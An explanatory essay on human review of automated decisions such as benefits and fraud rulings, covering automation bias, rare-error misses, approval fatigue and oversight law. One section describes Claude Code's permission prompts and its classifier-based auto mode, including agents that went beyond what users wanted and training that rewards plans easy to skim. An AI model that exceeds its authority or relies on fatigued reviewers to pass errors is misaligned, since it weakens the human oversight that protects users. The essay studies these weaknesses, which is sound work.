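# Human review of automated decisions: approving each one or investigating reported errors

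## What a human check on an automated decision is for

Benefit agencies, insurers, online platforms and employers now use software for many decisions that clerks once made, such as whom to pay, which claims to settle, which accounts to keep open and which applicants to interview. Here, an automated decision is a decision about a person or case that software makes or proposes for a person to confirm. The software may be a model trained on past cases or a short list of fixed rules, and the two look much the same to an applicant who is refused.

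Organisations that automate decisions often promise to keep a person involved, and lawmakers often require it. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) report that more than forty government policies in the United States require human oversight or involvement in algorithmic decisions. They define the "human in the loop" as an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision, and they complain that policymakers rarely state what they want that individual to do. Without such a statement, nobody can tell whether the check works.

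### The path of a claim

Suppose a woman claims unemployment benefit. She fills in a form, and the agency's software adds data from other databases, including wages filed by employers, tax records and earlier claims. The software then checks a rule, such as that her declared earnings must match the employer's figure, or computes a score that estimates from past cases how likely the claim is to be ineligible or fraudulent. A threshold turns the score into a decision to pay, refuse or demand money back. The agency sends a notice, and the decision takes effect. If she believes the decision is wrong and can find out where to write, she complains.

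People shape automated decisions in advance when they choose the data and set the threshold. Once the system is running, a person can still check a decision before it takes effect, check it afterwards when somebody asks, or check many decisions together.

In prior review, a person checks the system's output before it takes effect. This is what "human in the loop" usually means. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, says in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that oversight can matter most at this stage, because the operator can still stop a harmful output from reaching anyone. This is an advantage over correcting errors later, because a family that loses a month's income and wins it back on appeal will still have missed the rent.

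Once a decision has taken effect, correcting it depends on an error report, which is any signal that the decision may be wrong, such as a complaint, an appeal or a note from front-line staff. Investigation starts from such a report, establishes what went wrong and why, and corrects both the case and its cause. An appeals officer who re-decides one claim and closes the file has done only part of this work. To correct the cause, somebody has to find out which other claims went through the same rule or the same bad data, which means looking at many cases at once. A person doing this is outside the loop as Crootof and colleagues define it, because she takes no part in any single decision. They call their own definition misleading, but use it because most regulators think in those terms.

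Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect and penalize benefit fraud without human intervention. As Crootof and colleagues recount, the software flagged people for fraud, sent automated questionnaires to mailboxes that often went unmonitored, charged the recipients with fraud and, if no answer came, began to garnish their wages and tax refunds. The questionnaire in principle gave people a chance to object before the penalty, but the system treated silence as grounds to proceed, and many people did not answer because they had not seen it. A process that relies on people to report errors depends on notifying them at least as much as on handling their complaints.

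### Kinds of error

Some errors are one-off mistakes, such as when a clerk types a wrong digit, a payslip ends up in another person's file, or a claimant's circumstances fit none of the categories on the form. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system that encounters income records that conflict with the declared income, or hardship that no document shows. It recommends that such a system alert a human operator and, where necessary, hand over the case. A careful reviewer with the right papers can catch this kind of error because the evidence is in a single file.

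A systematic fault is a defect in data, rules, model or code that makes many decisions wrong in the same way. In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm to standardise school grades based on each school's past results. About 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, according to the EDPS, and disadvantaged students were disproportionately affected. Someone checking one student's result would have seen a plausible grade and a plausible school history. The fault was in the rule, and people found it by comparing results across schools. A whole department of reviewers can miss such a fault, because each reviewer sees only a few dozen cases and has no reason to connect them. A single well-handled complaint can expose it, and the correction then reaches everyone affected.

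Errors also differ in whom they favour. Some harm the person the decision is about, by wrongly denying a benefit, closing an account or alleging fraud, and that person may well notice. Others give the person something the rules do not allow. The person then has every reason to keep quiet, and the taxpayers or policyholders who pay for the error never see the file.

Prendergast (2003), in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, modeled how this asymmetry affects an office that relies on complaints. A claimant is equally likely to qualify for a benefit or not, and a correct decision is worth 1 to society and an incorrect one 0. The claimant knows the truth, but the official has only an imperfect signal, which becomes more accurate with effort. After the official decides, the claimant either complains or stays silent. The official's superior then investigates with a probability that he can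 set separately for each combination of decision and claimant response. If the investigation uncovers an error, the decision is corrected and the official is penalized.

Complaints make investigation more likely, and nobody complains about an undeserved award, so an official who fears the penalty for an error can lower her risk by approving claims. Prendergast shows that when this temptation is strong enough, the superior does best to ignore some legitimate complaints and to inspect cases without complaints more often than their error rate would justify. Both policies make an honest refusal less risky for the official, but the office then leaves uncorrected some errors that it had good reason to suspect.

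This argument depends heavily on the assumptions that complaining is almost no burden to the claimant and that an investigator who learns the facts is never mistaken. In the model, people therefore complain whenever an official has wronged them and at no other time. Actual complaints are a less reliable sign of error, because some people contest a correct refusal in the hope of a lucky outcome, and many with a good case never write. Andreasen and Best's *Consumer Response to Unsatisfactory Purchases* (1977) divides the life of a consumer complaint into stages, beginning with perceiving a problem and then voicing it; sellers hear about only a small share of the problems. A benefit claimant may not get past the first stage, since recognising a wrongful refusal requires some knowledge of the rule. The incentive to give in also applies only to people with careers to protect, such as a reviewer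 or a manager who chooses the threshold, and not to the score itself.

### The jobs of the person in the loop

Most people who ask for a human check have error correction in mind. Crootof and colleagues identify nine jobs for the human, but they warn that the list is illustrative and that one person often does several at once.

A reviewer may correct an automated decision in three ways. She may fix an output that is factually wrong. She may also adjust one that is right for most people but wrong in a particular case. For example, a program may calculate the risk of an operation as if blood transfusions were available, which makes the estimate wrong for a patient who refuses them on religious grounds. Or she may counteract a bias that the system has picked up from its data.

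In Michigan, human review left many errors uncorrected. A later audit found that 93 per cent of the fraud findings that MiDAS made without human involvement were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of those in which a human reviewer took part. Review may not explain the whole difference, because this was an audit and not an experiment, and the claims that reached a reviewer may have differed from the rest. Even if it does, the reviewers still approved many false accusations. After a class action, the state promised to involve a person in every fraud determination, although 44 per cent of the findings made that way had been wrong.

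Crootof and colleagues call the reasoning behind such remedies the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A policymaker sees a weakness in the software, adds a human who is strong on that point, and expects the combination to have the strengths of both. But the combination has weaknesses of its own. Automation gives people new tasks, some of which they do badly, such as staying vigilant through long stretches when nothing goes wrong. Another weakness is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output instead of checking it oneself.

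A human check can also provide reasons for a decision. Someone who has lost a benefit needs to know why, if only to decide whether to challenge the decision, and many models cannot supply a reason that would satisfy her. A person can, but the reason is useful to her only if it describes how the decision was made. A reviewer who defends a score without having understood it is rationalising after the fact. This may still make the decision look more legitimate, which helps the agency and may harm the claimant.

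The argument from dignity has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, letting software settle an important matter reduces a person to her data, and the presence of another human shows respect whatever that human does. In the weak form, respect lies in having somebody hear the particulars of the case and in being able to push back. Crootof and colleagues find the weak form more palatable. The choice affects how a process should be designed, because only the strong form requires a human in every decision before it takes effect. A hearing after a complaint can satisfy the weak form, at least for people who know to ask for one.

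A human check can also make someone liable for the decision. This is fair when that person has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision, but organisations also assign responsibility to people who have none of these. Crootof and colleagues call such a person a "liability sponge", a term they borrow from M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang for someone who takes the blame. Their example is the collision of the US Navy destroyer John S. McCain, whose touchscreen steering had let control pass between stations without the helmsmen noticing. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same navigation system for its destroyers.

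A human can also serve as a backstop when the system breaks down, slow a process that would otherwise run too fast, help the public deal with the system, or keep a job that software might have taken. Or the human can be a "stand-in", there to show that someone has acted on the risks of automation. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are currently stand-ins.

A check can fail completely at one of these jobs and do another well. Nominal review, which is prior review that exists on paper but hardly ever changes an outcome on its merits, corrects almost nothing. It does supply a signature, which identifies someone to name in a complaint or a lawsuit, and it adds some delay and gives the organisation something to mention in its annual report. The organisation gets most of what it wanted, which may be why the practice survives. A low rate of changed outcomes therefore counts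 heavily against review as a means of correction, but it does not settle whether to abolish a check, because it does not weaken the strong argument from dignity. Anyone who proposes dropping prior review has to say who will then give the reasons and hear the objections.

### Patrols and alarms

Political scientists faced a similar problem in the 1980s, when many believed that the US Congress neglected its duty to oversee federal agencies. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, replied that these critics were looking for the wrong kind of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress inspects a sample of what agencies do, on its own initiative, to look for violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up procedures for citizens and interest groups to report violations, and acts when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress sensibly prefers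 fire-alarm oversight.

A patrol spends most of its time on conduct that needs no correction. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, describe an alarm as a report of bad performance that reaches the overseer with little or no effort on the overseer's part, because somebody else has done the work of finding out. The prospect of an alarm may also deter misconduct. The overseer can decide how hard it is to raise an alarm. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, points out that Congress, when it designs an agency's procedures, can make access easier for the groups it wants to help. A benefits office makes the same choice when it sets an appeal deadline or decides whether to print a telephone number on its decision notices.

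Alarms have well-known defects. The people who raise them have a stake in the outcome, so their reports are not necessarily credible, as Bawn notes. People who benefit from an error, as Prendergast describes, never raise one. Cameron and Gordon, drawing on research on appeal courts, warn that if a judge signals too many marginal errors, the court above may start to ignore the signals. Overseers also choose which alarms to answer. In *Fire Alarms and the Congressional Control of the Bureaucracy*, Bellodi examined 13 million public comments on proposed agency rules and found that members of Congress respond selectively.

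McCubbins and Schwartz's analogy needs some adjustment for automated decisions. Investigating error reports corresponds to their fire alarm, but reviewing every case in advance goes further than their police patrol, which is closer to an audit sample, where reviewers draw decisions at random and decide them again from scratch. The alarms in Congress often come from organised groups, such as trade associations, which have the expertise to understand what an agency has done and a reputation to lose if they lie. People refused a benefit are usually alone and have to learn the rules first, so alarms may work much less well for them.

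With a fixed number of staff, a manager has to decide where an hour of human attention corrects the most harm. For prior review, the harm corrected in an hour is the number of cases a reviewer reads, times the share that are wrong, times the share of those wrong outputs that she overrides (her hit rate), times the harm each would have done, minus the harm she causes by overriding correct outputs. If two decisions in a hundred are wrong, reviewing the other ninety-eight can at best change nothing. An hour of investigation starts from cases that somebody already suspects, and a single finding may allow staff to correct hundreds of others with the same cause. But investigation starts after part of the harm is beyond repair, and it depends on somebody reporting a problem. Prior review could still correct more harm per hour where errors are frequent or irreversible, provided that reviewers notice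 wrong outputs.

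## Why reviewers approve what the system proposes

Even careful reviewers can approve wrong decisions. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied people who monitor machines, and in their experiments people with clear instructions and accurate instruments still missed errors. Some of the causes lie in human attention and others in how an organisation sets up the work. One cause is that errors are rare, which can make it reasonable to approve nearly everything.

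### Relying on an imperfect aid

Automation bias leads to errors of omission and errors of commission. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the software did not flag it, as when a benefits officer lets an overpayment through. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the software despite contradicting evidence, as when the officer confirms an accusation of fraud although a payslip in the file refutes it.

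The best-known experiment on both comes from Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and her colleagues Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes how 80 students flew a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer. They followed a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The experimenters warned this group that the aid sometimes made mistakes but that the gauges and the map never did.

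Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the unannounced events on average, compared with 3 per cent for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 65 per cent of the wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen, and almost a quarter of them followed all six.

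The students relied on the aid even though they underrated it. They thought its instructions were right about 82 per cent of the time, when they were right 94 per cent of the time, so blind faith does not explain their errors. They also didn't put the effort they saved into something else, since they steered no better than the others and found the task just as hard. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

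Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented the gap between the groups as a cause for alarm about modern cockpits. But the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of 100 events against 84 for those without it, so removing the aid would have lowered overall accuracy. The aid alone handled 88 events correctly, so the students using it added almost nothing to its accuracy, even though they had perfect instruments to check it against.

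In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tested some remedies. Some students worked in pairs, some saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction, and some learned in training that they had to verify each one. None of these measures reduced either kind of error. Students who heard beforehand about the two kinds of error made fewer commission errors (2.59 out of six, against 3.84 after ordinary training), but they missed just as many unannounced events. The result for pairs is discouraging for agencies that rely on a second signature, but it may overstate the problem because the second student also had a stack of multiplication problems to solve.

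A reviewer can approve a wrong output because she never opens the document that contradicts it, because she opens it but trusts the software more, or because she looks at the contradicting figure without taking it in. Later experiments with automated aids suggest that all three happen, so requiring her to open every document would fix only part of the problem.

### Fading attention and rare errors

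*Waved Through*, Voss's blog essay on checking the output of computers, recounts a 1948 experiment on fading attention. Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped twice its usual distance. Although they knew the jumps would come, the share they detected fell by ten to fifteen per cent within the first half hour.

Mackworth's observers could miss a jump of the clock hand by looking away for a moment, whereas a claims file stays open until the reviewer deals with it. The reviewer can still overlook an error in the file, and experiments on visual search suggest that this is more likely when errors are rare.

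Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. When tools were rare, they also decided much faster that an image held no tool. In a test where some targets appeared more often than others, people missed 11 per cent of the common ones, 25 per cent of the rarer ones and 52 per cent of the rarest.

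Other psychologists suspected that people were answering too fast. Someone who has pressed the "nothing here" key ninety times in a row may press it again before she has finished looking. When experimenters let people correct their last answer, those people caught many of these slips. But the effect persisted in a harder task, finding guns and knives in realistic X-ray images of luggage, even when people could correct their last answer. Reviewing a benefit file is probably more like searching luggage than searching the simple pictures, so an "undo" button may not help much.

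Experts at their normal work show a similar pattern. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the daily work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital over nine months. This raised the cancer rate in the screening service from about 0.3 per cent of cases to about 1 per cent, and no radiologist reported recognising an added case. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in one session of about three hours, so half the cases they saw showed cancer.

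The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers in their daily work and 12 per cent of the same cancers in the session. Of the 15 cancers missed in daily work, seven were found by all six readers in the session, and each of the other eight was found by at least one. The false alarm rate among healthy cases was 20 per cent in daily work and 27 per cent in the session, but that difference was not statistically significant.

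Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer. In the session, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on the answer. They missed fewer cancers there, though one would expect this knowledge to make them less careful. An experiment that varied only the frequency of cancer would be hard to run, because radiologists in a clinic would notice at once if half of their patients had cancer.

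*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists similar findings for driving hazards, luggage and skin lesions. These are all visual tasks, and comparing a payslip with a declaration may work differently. Rarity can also have the opposite effect. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) discusses cases where people widen their idea of what counts as a target as real targets become scarce. Feedback may determine which effect appears. A claims reviewer often never learns whether she was right, so these experiments do not show which effect to expect in her work.

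### When approving nearly everything is sensible

Evans and colleagues suggest that people usually miss rare things because they have a sound habit of assuming the common explanation. For example, somebody who sees an odd light in the sky does well to assume that it is an aircraft. Signal detection theory makes this argument precise.

Suppose each file gives the reviewer an impression, x, of how wrong the output looks. This impression is normally distributed with a mean of −1 for correct outputs and +1 for wrong ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. The distance between the means, here 2, is the reviewer's sensitivity, d′, which measures how well she can tell wrong outputs from correct ones. The distributions overlap, so an unusual but correct output can look worse than a plausible wrong one. She therefore needs a cut-off, called the criterion c, and overrides every output whose x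 is above it.

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The reviewer's hit rate is Φ(1 − c), and her false-alarm rate, the share of correct outputs that she overrides, is Φ(−1 − c). Lowering the criterion c raises both rates, so she can catch more errors only by overriding more correct outputs.

The best criterion depends on how common errors are. A wrong output is e^(2x) times as likely as a correct one to produce an impression of x. But if 2 per cent of outputs are wrong, there are 49 correct outputs for every wrong one. If missed errors and false alarms are equally bad, an override makes sense only when e^(2x) exceeds 49. The best criterion is then c = ln(49)/2 = 1.95, which gives a hit rate of about 17 per cent and a false-alarm rate of about 0.16 per cent. If a missed error is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, this exactly offsets the rarity of errors, and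 the best criterion is c = 0, with a hit rate of 84 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 16 per cent.

For 10,000 decisions, of which 200 are wrong, the results are as follows, rounded to whole cases:

| How the reviewer decides | Criterion | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs overridden | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | none | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Makes as few mistakes as possible | 1.95 | 34 | 166 | 16 | 181 |
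| Makes equal numbers of both mistakes | 1.25 | 80 | 120 | 120 | 240 |
| Treats a missed error as 49 times worse | 0 | 168 | 32 | 1,555 | 1,587 |

The reviewer who makes as few mistakes as possible approves 99.5 per cent of the outputs. She reads every file and is skilled, yet she prevents less than a tenth of the mistakes that would occur without her. A manager who looks only at approval rates could hardly tell her from someone who signs without reading. If half of all outputs were wrong, she would catch 84 per cent of the wrong ones with the same skill.

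People may not calculate in this way. *False Feedback Increases Detection of Low-Prevalence Targets in Visual Search* (2012) proposes instead that people try to make about as many misses as false alarms. This leads to the same criterion as minimising mistakes when half of the outputs are wrong, but when 2 per cent are wrong it produces 240 mistakes, more than if nobody had reviewed the cases.

In benefits decisions, one kind of error is often more harmful than the other. A wrongful refusal may cause a family to lose its home, while a wrongful override costs the agency some money. If the agency accounts for this difference and the reviewer sets her criterion at zero, she will override about 1,720 outputs, and nine out of ten of them will be mistaken overrides. Her manager may well conclude that she is bad at her job and tell her to trust the system more.

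Telling reviewers to be more careful may only move their criterion, which is how strong the signs of error must be before they reject a decision. Better evidence in the file, or more knowledge of the subject, raises their sensitivity (d′), which is their ability to tell wrong decisions from correct ones. With d′ = 3 instead of 2, reviewers using the criterion that minimises mistakes would catch 58 per cent of wrong decisions and reject only about 0.26 per cent of correct ones.

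The calculation also assumes that the reviewer knows how often the system is wrong. The reviewers in Michigan may have thought that errors were rare, although 44 per cent of the fraud findings they took part in were wrong. A reviewer who believes that a system is 98 per cent accurate, and sets her criterion accordingly, catches only 17 per cent of the wrong outputs even when half of all outputs are wrong. She would need feedback to discover her mistake, and in Michigan much of that feedback never arrived because the questionnaires went unread.

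### The answer on the screen

Reviewers usually see the system's proposal before they have formed a view of their own. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists anchoring among the biases that weaken human oversight. People agree with a system's decision more readily if they see it before they have made up their minds. The proposal also changes the task, because a caseworker reviewing a refusal checks whether anything is wrong with it rather than working out from scratch what the claimant is entitled to. She can stop looking as soon as the refusal seems defensible.

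Experience is only a limited protection. Wrong suggestions from decision-support software have made radiologists less accurate at reading mammograms, whatever their level of experience.

In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, on Oxford Law Blogs, Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova summarise their test of whether people correct a proposal where it most needs correction. In 2021 they asked 292 students at ETH Zurich, a technical university, to predict how well other people had done in a maths test, based on short personal profiles. The students could get an estimate from a statistical model or from another person. Sele and Chugunova chose human estimates that almost exactly matched the model's, and told the students that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average.

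The students were less likely to adjust an estimate from the model than an almost identical one from a person. Their adjustments made the final predictions less accurate. They were also less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small ones, and tended to change them by less when they did. A human check ought to stop large errors and leave small ones alone.

The students had little to go on besides a short profile, and they were not experts in predicting test results. A reviewer with no independent information has a sensitivity of zero, and in the model above her best policy is to override nothing. Sele and Chugunova accept that the outcome will vary with the reviewer's expertise and her access to the information the system used. The result gives a benefits agency reason to check what information its reviewers have that the software lacks.

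The students still liked being able to adjust the estimate. When they had to accept it unchanged, they chose the model over the equally accurate person 66 per cent of the time. The option to adjust raised this by 7 percentage points, and students who had it felt more confident in their predictions. Human oversight thus made the students more willing to accept the algorithm, but it made the results worse. An organisation that wants its staff or customers to accept an automated system therefore has a reason to keep the human check even if it corrects no errors.

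Explanations may not solve the problem. A reviewer who gets a reason with a score has something to test, but she also has a justification for agreeing. Mitchell and colleagues point to evidence that users rarely engage with explanations in detail and that an explanation can itself anchor their judgment. The reviewer could instead decide before she sees the proposal, but this would lose much of the time the software was supposed to save.

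### Skill, time and paperwork

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, the more a system can do, the more its operators' skills and awareness of the situation decline, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. The system handles the routine cases, which people learn from, and leaves operators with the exceptions, which demand the most skill.

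A caseworker who has decided benefits claims for ten years may know that a certain employer always files its wage reports late, so an apparent mismatch in March means nothing. She learned this from hundreds of ordinary claims. After the office automates those claims, she stops learning such things, and her successor, who has only confirmed the system's outputs, never learns them. Approval rates may rise over the years without any improvement in the software because fewer people in the office know enough to disagree with it.

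Mitchell and colleagues argue that this loss of skill already affects people who work with AI. They cite research that links heavy use of AI tools to weaker critical thinking and poorer recognition of abnormal cases, though they describe some of this evidence as early. Their position paper presents no new data. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to evaluate, while an AI agent asks the user to authorise actions within a plan already under way.

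Skill is little help to a reviewer who lacks time to check each case, so the manager who sets her quota in effect decides how much she can notice. A reviewer with a quota of 200 cases in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each. If it takes a minute to open the wage record and another to find the claimant's letter, she has no time left to compare them. Whether she catches an error then depends on the summary screen, which shows the same information the software used.

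Software reviewers face similar limits. Voss reports that SmartBear, which makes programming tools, studied about 2,500 code reviews at Cisco and put the useful limit at 200 to 400 lines of code in one sitting. Reviewers found fewer defects when they went faster than about 500 lines an hour, or after more than 60 to 90 minutes at the screen.

In 2023 former employees of the American health insurer Cigna told ProPublica that when software found a mismatch between diagnosis and treatment, company doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Cigna rejected that description and said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. If the former employees were right, the doctors' medical expertise could not have helped, because they did not look at the evidence.

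Office rules can make reviewers even more likely to approve. Many forms let the reviewer approve with one click but require a written reason for an override, because an unexplained override may hide favouritism or prejudice. This makes overriding more work than approving, which can greatly lower the hit rate. Suppose the reviewer from the example, who wants to make as few mistakes as possible, regards writing the reason as half as bad as making a mistake. She will then override only when she is at least 75 per cent sure that the output is wrong, up from just over 50 per cent. Her criterion rises from 1.95 to about 2.5, and her hit rate drops from 17 per cent to about 7 per cent.

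The reviewer also has to protect herself. If she overrides the system and is wrong, the mistake is hers alone, and her written reasons are on file. If she approves a wrong output, she can point to the software, and in most cases nobody will ever ask. In Prendergast's model, officials lean towards approving claims because only refusals draw complaints. Officials who use software can also protect themselves by agreeing with it, whether it proposes to pay or to refuse.

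### Approval fatigue

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. By default, it used to ask for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says these prompts led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users accepted 93 per cent of the prompts.

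Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) that users approve 97 per cent of commands. Most of those commands may well be harmless, in which case a careful user would approve nearly all of them, so the figure does not prove inattention. The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent proposes, so they do sometimes object. But plans are partly a matter of taste, and a user may reject one without having found an error.

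Researchers have to plant bad outputs to learn whether people notice them. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and told them only that they were taking part in a coding study. During each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

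The testers worked in a test environment, so they had little to lose. A programmer with her own files at stake might be more alert. But the testers also knew that somebody was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. The decline over the session looks like fading vigilance, though it may be partly because testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt more often than those who read.

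Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was promoting a replacement for the prompts. In "auto mode", a second AI model checks the agent's commands and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It blocked 89 per cent of the commands in the experiment. In 800 cases a tester approved a command that the checker blocked, while in only six cases a tester refused one that it allowed. In an earlier Anthropic test on 52 commands from real sessions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the checker missed 17 per cent. The company conceded that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews each action carefully. The case for replacing human reviewers therefore depends on comparing the software with how they behave in practice.

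According to Anthropic, about half of the active users of the command-line version had already written rules that let certain commands run without a prompt, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts turned off entirely. A benefits officer usually can't turn off approval requests, so even if she is too fatigued to review cases carefully, the agency's records will show that she approved every one in person.

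Mitchell and colleagues add that the person who supervises an agent is usually also the person who wants the work finished, so each refusal delays her own project. The agent also produces plans, commands and explanations faster than she can read them, so she relies on shortcuts. Experienced developers, for instance, tend to trust the agent's plan to describe what it will do, or to assume that code is correct because it passed its automated tests.

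These shortcuts could also affect the system over time. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate AI models. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make later errors harder to notice. They do not claim to have observed this. A fraud model retrained on reviewers' past approvals would carry the same risk, because every wrong accusation the reviewers had confirmed would count as correct.

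More automation also means more to review. Voss cites figures from LinearB, which analyses the work of software teams, on about 8.1 million proposed code changes in 4,800 organisations. Teams that rely heavily on AI accept about 98 per cent more changes than others. The time per review has risen steeply, and a growing share of changes goes through with no recorded review. This can happen without anyone deciding to abolish the check, because software can increase the number of decisions much faster than an organisation can add people competent to judge them.

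### Blame for the person who signed

When a wrong decision comes to light, it can be traced to the reviewer who signed it. M.C. Elish, who helped coin the term "liability sponge", also calls the position of such people a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. Elish argues that the operator of an automated system protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

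One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, and they stalled the aircraft. Their serious mistakes are only part of the explanation. Automation contributed to those mistakes, because pilots of highly automated aircraft get little practice at this kind of flying, as Bainbridge's irony would predict.

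A caseworker who confirms a false accusation of fraud was in a weaker position than a pilot to catch the error, because her screen may have shown no sign of it. An investigator who finds her signature on the decision still has to establish what she could see, how long she had for the case and what consequences she would have faced for overriding the system. If the agency disciplines her without finding this out, her successor will work to the same quota and see the same screen.

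## What the law asks of the reviewer

Lawmakers who require a human check usually let the employer decide how many cases the reviewer must handle and what her screen shows. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policy documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of public-sector algorithms. More than half are laws or bills, eight are official guidance, and ten concern risk scores that American courts and child-protection workers use.

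Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Fourteen stress discretion, meaning that an official must stay free to depart from the software's recommendation. Only seven call for "meaningful" human input, which would exclude a reviewer who approves decisions without examining them.

A restriction on solely automated decisions gives organisations an incentive to add a token human. An insurer that lets software refuse claims outright falls under the restriction. On a literal reading, it can avoid the restriction by paying a clerk to press a button after each refusal, and the faster she works, the less it spends. These restrictions also don't cover many of the systems that have drawn public protest, because in courts and child protection a person already makes the final decision.

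The Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on discretion in *State v. Loomis* (2016) when it allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so one that is not allowed to change any is useless.

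The documents that call for meaningful input do not define it precisely. Green finds three components in them: reviewers have the competence and authority to disagree with the system, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on its output. Enough time for review is not one of the components, although a reviewer with two minutes per case can do little with these three.

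### Green's objections and his proposal

Green argues that people cannot do what these policies expect of them. Much of his evidence concerns automation bias, but he also cites how officials behave on the job. London police officers who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. American judges depart from risk scores, but often to detain people whose scores favored release, and they tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

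Green also argues that human oversight protects institutions from blame for adopting systems they should never have adopted. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match, their chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and noted that the detective and his commanding officer had been disciplined. He had also admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the officers investigated badly, but they had not chosen the software.

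He proposes that an agency justify a system in writing before using it, not that it drop the human and let the software run alone. The agency would have to show that the use is acceptable, which in his view rules out police facial recognition, and that the decision does not depend on judgement that fixed rules cannot supply. It would also have to show that the algorithm is accurate and fair at this task. If it plans to have people oversee the system, it would have to test that oversight, first on laypeople in a laboratory and then on the officials who will do the work. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, adopted a similar procedure for surveillance technology in 2018, in which the city council decides.

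### Whether law can improve review

Green's evidence shows that a right to override does little by itself, but not what would happen if a law also gave the reviewer half an hour per case, documents that the software never had, and the results of later appeals. Green calls the upper limit of human oversight an open empirical question. He mentions experiments in which people did better when they made a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's, and an evaluation of a child-protection tool whose users overrode many of its errors.

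Some of the overrides he counts as harmful are also hard to assess. A judge who detains someone with a low risk score may have a reason that the score leaves out, such as a threat to a witness. That possibility does not explain why defendants with the same score fare differently by race.

Green's most persuasive argument against human review is that agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than people, and then ask people to correct them. This argument holds when the reviewer and the software work from the same data. But a caseworker who can telephone the employer can get information the software lacks, and a law could require her to call.

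Green's own proposal might fail in the same way as the policies he criticises. Written justifications can become a formality, just as signatures can, and a city councillor with forty pages of statistics may be no better able to judge a system than a caseworker with a score is to judge a case. Green offers no evidence that agencies make better decisions after going through such a process. But the process does involve examining the whole system before it harms anyone, so it could expose a bad rule like Ofqual's. The tests he wants would also legally require agencies to show that their reviewers catch errors, which would give agencies a reason to provide reviewers with time and information. His evidence therefore counts against laws that only require a human reviewer, but much less against laws that also require proof that the review is effective.

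As of late 2026, some of the main rules require a person to act before a decision takes effect, while others let the affected person ask for human review afterwards. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, does both, but for different decisions.

| Rule | Before the decision takes effect | After the person objects |
|---|---|---|
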